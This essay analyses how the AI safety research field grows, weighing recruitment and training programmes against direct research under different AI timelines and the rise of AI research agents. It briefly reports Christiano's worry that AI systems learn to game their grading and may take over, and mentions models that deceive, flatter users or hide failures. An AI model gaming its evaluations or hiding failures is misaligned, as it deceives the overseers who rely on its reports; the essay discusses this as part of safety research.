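On September 9, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the following days, which grew when the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown. According to Fortune (2026), Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. A similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had 6.1 million.

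None of this can explain growth up to 2025, and no count of researchers yet includes anyone who joined because of Coxon. It could greatly affect later growth. If one person took up technical safety research for every million views, the field would gain 100 people, equal to a sixth of the technical field in 2025.

Interest had also been rising for reasons other than his post, possibly before it. Kairos, which runs training programmes and supports student groups, said in 2026 that applications to its mentoring programme SPAR had risen from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months. Many applicants cited recent developments, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. Kairos thought the number of strong applications had also risen, but more slowly than the total.

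SPAR expected to accept well over 500 people from those 6,000 applications, so thousands of interested applicants would probably not get a place. When interest exceeds the number of places, an extra mentor or organiser may add more people to the field than before, even if the interest came from news events rather than the programmes' own recruiting. Exogenous growth in the number of people who want to join can therefore make recruiting less necessary and training more useful.

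How much growth training causes depends on whether there are jobs for the people who finish. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will graduate from research programmes in 2026. If the 1,100 people McAleese counted in 2025 increased by 40% in a year, the fastest rate his surveys suggest for the whole field, that would add 440 jobs, or about one for every five fellows. Competition may be less severe, because some fellows attend more than one programme and others will go to universities or employers that McAleese missed. Even so, a good junior candidate probably often takes a place that another would have filled. Żurek thinks the real shortages are of senior mentors, experienced managers, field-builders and grantmakers, and Kairos began putting more effort into training generalists in 2026.

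Kairos says that about 80 people who took part in its programmes now have full-time jobs at core safety organisations, and it attributes a large fraction of these careers mainly to its own work. Its reasons are that many of the 80 hadn't been involved with any other safety programme, and that it surveys people before and after they take part. The first reason is weaker than it sounds, because somebody who read about Claude Mythos and then applied to SPAR might have applied to one of the 16 other programmes in the audit if SPAR hadn't existed.

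### A rough estimate of recruitment's share

The available figures allow only a crude estimate of how much growth the programmes caused. In the 2023 survey, 60% of people named a funded programme as a major influence. The 2022 alignment course's organisers thought 19% (20 out of 105) of the people who entered the field after the course would not have done so without it. The figure for AI Safety Camp is 38% (8 out of 21). If these percentages held for the whole field, programmes would have caused between 11% (60% × 19%) and 23% (60% × 38%) of its growth.

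At that level, the break-even recruitment rate in the earlier example is between 0.35 and 0.37. This is close to the exogenous case, in which none of the growth depends on the field's own recruits and the rate is 0.39. If all of the growth depended on them, the rate would be 0.18.

The estimate may be too low because it excludes people who would have joined the field later without the programmes, and everyone who joined because a researcher supervised them, hired them or wrote something they admired. Growth from researchers' influence is endogenous too, but most of it is as much a reason to do research as to recruit. The estimate could also be too high, since many survey respondents were reached through the programmes and the calculation assumes that no recruit took a job from someone equally good. The estimate is a guess based on three poor samples, and a proper study would be more useful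 than refining it.

### A study that could separate the causes

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants just above and just below a programme's admission line, a method called regression discontinuity. Suppose a programme scores every applicant and accepts those with 70 or more. Applicants who score 71 and 69 are probably about equally able and motivated, so if many more of those who scored 71 are working in safety eighteen months later, the programme is the likely reason. The scores already exist, and most applicants' careers are visible on LinkedIn, so the study could use past applicants, with proper protection for their data.

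The method works only if small differences in score mean little. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior colleagues early on and again later. The typical rating moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale, and one of the two people who did best had started out "below average".

MATS is an obvious place to try it, though its admissions process has no single cutoff. According to an unsigned analysis of MATS applications, about 2,200 people applied for the summer of 2026. A scoring system reduced them to about 600, and mentors then ranked the ones they liked, which led to about 120 offers. The cutoff at 600 is sharp, but few of the people just above it can have received an offer, so comparing applicants on either side of it would reveal little. It would be better to compare the last person each mentor accepted with the first one left on the waiting list.

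With about 100 mentors, each group would have roughly 100 people. A study of that size can reliably detect a difference of about 20 percentage points, such as 70% of one group working in safety and 50% of the other. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 400 people in each group, so Thomas-Walters suggests that programmes pool their data.

Readers reasonably objected that a few exceptional people may produce most of a programme's benefit, and that these people are never near the cutoff. Thomas-Walters replied that such people are also the most likely to have entered the field without help. That is plausible, but a programme might still change what an exceptional person does within the field. Marius Hobbhahn had been preparing for safety research for years when he joined MATS, and he says that Apollo Research, the safety organisation he later founded, would not exist without MATS.

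The comparison has two further weaknesses as a way to explain the field's growth. First, someone whom MATS rejects may get into a different programme and then find a safety job. The study would count that person as having succeeded without training, and so would underestimate what the programmes achieve together. Second, if someone MATS accepts takes a job that a rejected applicant would have got, the study would count a gain of one researcher when the field has gained nobody. Asking employers whom they would have hired instead would help with the second problem, and Thomas-Walters thinks a single question to the hiring manager might be enough.

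Kidd resists the stronger idea of choosing fellows by lottery because he thinks advanced AI may be only a few years away and mentors won't volunteer to work with people they didn't choose. Neither objection applies to a study of past applicants. ML4Good, which runs short training camps, responded to the audit by publishing its own impact assessment, and plans to follow up with applicants rejected from its next cohort.

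Comparing places rather than people would better separate the effect of recruitment from that of outside events such as ChatGPT. A funder with money to start student groups at 20 universities a year could list 40 suitable ones and choose at random which 20 get a group first. Students at all 40 would see the same news and the same salaries. If more graduates of the first 20 than of the other 20 went into AI safety, the groups would be the most likely cause. The funder could also see from the other 20 how many people join without a group.

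## How soon recruits become useful

A new researcher adds to the field's headcount on the day she joins, but she may do little useful research for a year or more. If a field of 600 has been growing by 21% a year, 104 of its members arrived in the past twelve months. The field does the work of 496 people if newcomers take a year to become useful, and of 410 if they take two.

While growth stays steady, this delay doesn't affect the growth rate, because the number of trained people also rises by 21% a year, a year or two behind the headcount. But when recruitment speeds up, the headcount overstates growth in useful work. Suppose training takes two years and the field's growth suddenly rises to 40% a year. After two years, the headcount will have risen by 96%, to 1,176, but the number of trained researchers will have risen by only 46%, to 600, because everyone who finished training in that time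 joined before the change. The jump in applications that Kairos reported in 2026 might be the start of such an acceleration.

McAleese counted staff rather than trainees, so many people in his figures had probably already finished most of their training. The delay matters more to anyone who measures growth by the number of people taking courses.

### From a first course to useful work

Nobody seems to have published the typical time from a first training programme to a first safety job. The personal histories in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* suggest that the time from first interest to safety work varies widely. Marius Hobbhahn received a book on superintelligent AI in his first week at university in 2015 and founded Apollo Research after taking part in MATS in early 2023. Ryan Kidd returned to the idea of near-term advanced AI around 2020 and was helping to run MATS by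 late 2022. Neel Nanda spent the year after his degree on three safety internships. He calls his work in the first "kind of useless impact wise" and doesn't think he achieved much in the second either. But the internships showed him what the career was like, and Anthropic then offered him a job.

Bergal chose these people because their work now looks valuable, so the average recruit may take longer or give up. The 2022 alignment course that BlueDot Impact analysed gives a broader sample. About a third of the participants who weren't already working on safety were doing so one to two years later.

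The programmes themselves take up little of this time. The autumn 2026 MATS fellowship lasts ten weeks. Looking for a job can take much longer. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* describes how its writer spent about seven months of 2025 mainly applying for jobs and fellowships. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. It describes one candidate who went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Employers could make recruits useful sooner by making hiring decisions faster, without any change in training.

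### Too few mentors and posts

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 5.7% of applicants to the summer 2026 programme received offers. MATS is now moving to three cohorts a year. If cohorts stay the same size, it would need about 300 mentor places a year for 360 fellows. The number of mentor places would be half the number of technical researchers McAleese counted in 2025, though one person can mentor in several cohorts.

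Employers also lack senior people to supervise beginners. John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and found that this shortage was a major limit on growth at technical organisations. Even organisations with money to hire often want only people who can work independently. Some interviewees said a three-month fellowship is too short to tell whether someone can do that or does well only under close supervision.

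A hypothetical example shows why they are so cautious. Suppose a senior researcher gets three times as much done as a beginner and spends a fifth of her time supervising each one. A beginner then adds one year of beginner's work in his first year, but supervising him reduces her output by the equivalent of 0.6 years of that work. If he needs two-fifths of her time, the loss is 1.2 years, so hiring him reduces the organisation's output that year.

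Junior posts are also scarce. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, which covers public listings at eight safety organisations, classes only 6% of openings as accessible to people early in their careers, while 46% have an explicitly senior title. Apollo Research had far more good applicants than posts in its early hiring rounds. According to *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market*, safety organisations could choose people who would contribute almost immediately, whereas other industries expect to spend a few months training new staff. Applicants to safety organisations therefore have to get that training elsewhere.

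Posts can stay empty for months even when many people apply. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports 670 applications for a single special-projects post, and one hiring manager who routinely saw at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance. Some employers would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. They have some reason to be cautious, since one organisation found that people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in trial work. But an eight-month vacancy uses up 22% of the remaining time if advanced AI is three years away, and only 4% if it is fifteen years away. An employer who expects advanced AI soon should therefore accept a higher risk of a bad hire.

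*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) finds that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and many take fewer people than they have room for. Its author suspects that fellowships miss promising people partly by chance, because reviewers have little time for each application and someone who suits one programme may not suit another.

The field may also be training people for the wrong jobs. Christopher Clay argued in 2025 that most programmes select and train researchers, although the field has a greater need for leaders, policy specialists and people who can speak to the public. He counted more than 20 full-time fellowships. Only three were for roles other than research, and each accepted at most 2% of its applicants. Someone who would be excellent in government but is only fairly good at research may never get into a programme. One reader with hiring experience replied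 that he could teach a researcher to manage people, but couldn't teach a professional manager enough about the technical work to set priorities.

The reply is convincing for managers of research teams but less so for operations staff. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that a good head of operations might allow an organisation to hire several more researchers. If so, the engineer could do more for research by recruiting one such person than another researcher. Such people are hard to find because employers want both experience and commitment to the field's aims, and most candidates have only one.

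People who can't find a safety job may use their training to make AI more powerful instead. One reader of Bergal's post raised this worry, and someone from MATS replied that its alumni hold eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. The same person from MATS guessed that one new safety researcher makes up for about 100 new capabilities researchers, because so few people work on safety. Another reader objected that some safety research speeds up AI development, an effect that neither figure includes.

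### How training time changes the break-even rate

The next table extends the earlier break-even calculation to recruits who become useful between six months and three years from today. In the first three columns of results, everyone knows the deadline and growth is exogenous. In the last two, deadlines of 3, 5 and 15 years are equally likely and the field grows by 21% a year.

| Time until a recruit is useful | 3 years | 5 years | 15 years | Uncertain, exogenous growth | Uncertain, endogenous growth |
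|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 1 year | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 2 years | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 3 years | No number is enough | 0.50 | 0.08 | 1.0 | 0.46 |

Whether the engineer's recruits train for six months or three years hardly matters if AI arrives in fifteen years, but if it arrives in three, recruiting can help only with the shorter training. When the arrival date is uncertain, lengthening training from six months to three years more than triples the number of recruits she needs, whichever kind of growth she assumes. Switching from endogenous to exogenous growth has a smaller effect, roughly doubling that number.

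The break-even rates count only recruits who do useful work in posts that nobody equally good would otherwise have filled. If only one trainee in five qualifies, a rate of 0.33 means training about 1.7 people a year, and a rate of 1.0 means training five.

### The objection from short deadlines

In November 2026 Paul Christiano said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'*. He worries that training rewards AI systems for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Anyone who shares this view has a strong reason to do research now. Christiano also argued in 2023 that safety work done close to a catastrophe is worth much more than earlier work. If he is right about both, the period when safety work is worth much more may already have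 begun.

Even if the risk of AI arriving within three years is high, it may arrive later. If deadlines of 3 and 15 years are equally likely and exogenous growth is 21%, the break-even rate is 0.33 for a recruit who needs six months to become useful and 1.9 for one who needs three years. Someone who accepts Christiano's warning can therefore still argue for recruiting people, but only those who will become useful quickly.

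Bergal's main answer is that many recruits are useful within a year. One commenter added that some school pupils are too. Julian Hazell, her colleague at Coefficient Giving, says he would probably have found his way into AI governance anyway, but that a grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster. When the deadline is near, the time saved is a larger share of a career.

Later in her post, she says she would also like to see more programmes for mid-career professionals, and introductory workshops for policymakers, journalists and academics. This work depends less on training beginners, since these people already have skills or influence and may need only to learn about the problem. That may be too optimistic, because many of the experienced professionals in *New talent is coming to AI safety* had spent hundreds of hours trying to enter the field.

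Bergal also notes that people can do field-building alongside another job. For example, full-time students at Stanford started MATS. The engineer could run a weekend workshop and lose only a few days of research, so the workshop would need to achieve much less to be worthwhile than a full year of field-building would.

In the comments, the reader who feared that half of new entrants would never catch up with AI systems expected very capable AI in 2028. Someone replied that little of the good people do in AI safety comes from their research, and that more comes from helping others understand the situation and building tools that might help governments or companies cooperate. The same person also argued that the most able newcomers already use AI models to learn faster.

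The first reader accepted that the objection applied much less to policy and communications, but thought that newcomers who can't contribute to research will struggle to find mentors and collaborators. The reader also expected that AI agents could soon replace newcomers who manage other agents, unless those newcomers know a good deal about AI safety. This seems the most serious form of the objection, because faster training helps only if there is still a job for the recruit afterwards.

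### Ord's advice in 2014 and 2026

In his 2014 essay, Ord recommended building the field first and doing most of the research later. He afterward added a note accepting Cotton-Barratt's argument that AI might arrive early, when few people have worked on AI safety. He called this a major additional reason for early research and said the effect could be large.

*Broad Timelines*, which Ord published in March 2026, no longer recommends that order. He argues that people working on AI risk should prepare for early and late arrival at the same time because the date is so uncertain. He thinks they already put a lot of effort into the early case, and may even be betting on it, but probably undervalue projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field, building a movement or training promising students.

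He puts the probability of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so he thinks a book that takes that long to have an effect loses only a fifth of its expected value. If someone's best option would take five to ten years to have an effect, he guesses that it will still be her best option about half the time after she accounts for the chance that AI arrives first.

He has also come to think that direct work is more valuable now, because safety work is probably more neglected than it will be later. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk that a slow project finishes too late.

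So the engineer would get different advice from the two essays. In 2014 Ord would have told her to build the field, and to do research only if it served that purpose. Now he would ask which of the two she is unusually well placed to do. He now expects a wait of about 12 years, down from 25 to 35, but he hasn't moved on to the last stage of his original plan, in which most people do specialist technical work.

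Slow training looks better under his forecast than in the table above. Suppose we represent the forecast as a 20% chance of AI in 3 years, a 30% chance in 8 and a 50% chance in 20. With 21% exogenous growth, the break-even rate is 0.27 for a recruit who needs one year and 0.58 for one who needs three.

His examples of successful long projects are less reassuring, because neither shows what a new movement could achieve in five years. Giving What We Can, which he and Will MacAskill launched to encourage people to donate to effective charities, has gained more than 10,000 members in 17 years. AI governance took ten years to grow from an idea that Allan Dafoe had to explain to him into a field with hundreds of practitioners.

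### Research by AI agents

AI agents don't need years of training or a mentor. Once a model can do a piece of safety research, an organisation can run as many copies as its computing budget allows. Research labour could then grow with computing power, even without new recruits.

The engineer's choice would not affect this growth. The growth would differ from a steady inflow of human researchers because capable agents will probably appear before the most dangerous systems do, whether those arrive early or late. Suppose agents contribute 10,000 researcher-years shortly before any of the three deadlines in the table. The value of a year of research done now would fall by about three-quarters, while the value of a recruit who needs a year to become useful would fall by only about two-thirds. The break-even rate would therefore fall from 0.33 to 0.25.

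The best evidence that agents can do such work comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

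This result is important because those researchers would have been expensive to recruit. But the agents could try many methods and keep the ones that worked because somebody had already identified the failures and found ways to measure them. Much of safety research is deciding what to measure, particularly for systems that might hide their failures.

Models are much worse at judging which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this in *TASTE* (August 2026) by asking models to choose between the safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would score 50% on average, but with only 92 pairs it would score 60% or more about one time in 25. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), two scored near chance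 and one scored below it.

This evidence may mean that recruits matter less, because agents will soon do the tasks beginners now start on. It may also mean that people who can choose problems and check results matter more, because each will direct a large amount of AI labour. Both could be true of different recruits.

The table shows how much the result depends on whether the person the engineer recruits can direct AI agents. It uses the same three equally likely deadlines and 21% exogenous growth, and assumes that everyone who can direct agents gets ten times as much done in the last two years before AI arrives. A recruit who can't direct them contributes nothing in those two years, because agents have taken over her work.

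| Time until a recruit is useful | Break-even rate if she can direct agents | Break-even rate if agents replace her |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 1 year | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| 2 years | 0.07 | 1.1 |
| 3 years | 0.11 | 2.0 |

For a recruit who needs a year of training, the rates differ by a factor of about 16. The tenfold increase is hypothetical, but any large increase gives the same pattern. Even three years of training can be worthwhile if it produces someone who can direct agents well, because that recruit has a lower break-even rate than one who is ready in six months but is then replaced by agents.

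Teichman's interviews suggest that senior engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while juniors often accept code that others then have to rewrite. The organisations he spoke to expect to need fewer junior people for technical tasks within two to five years, and more people with research taste, meaning the ability to pick promising questions and judge how much work each one needs. Most of the technical organisations expect people who can create entirely new lines of research to become more valuable within two years.

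In his July 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord gives a further reason to value good judgement. He fears that AI may speed up capabilities research more than safety research, leaving the field less prepared for each new level of capability. People who could direct agents towards useful safety work would then be especially scarce.

Judgement may also become harder to teach. Ord points out that a researcher who hands a four-hour task to an AI system misses the understanding she would have gained by doing it herself. Beginners have usually developed research taste by doing many such tasks under a mentor. If they delegate most of these tasks to AI, they will produce results sooner but may take longer to become the kind of researcher the field still needs.
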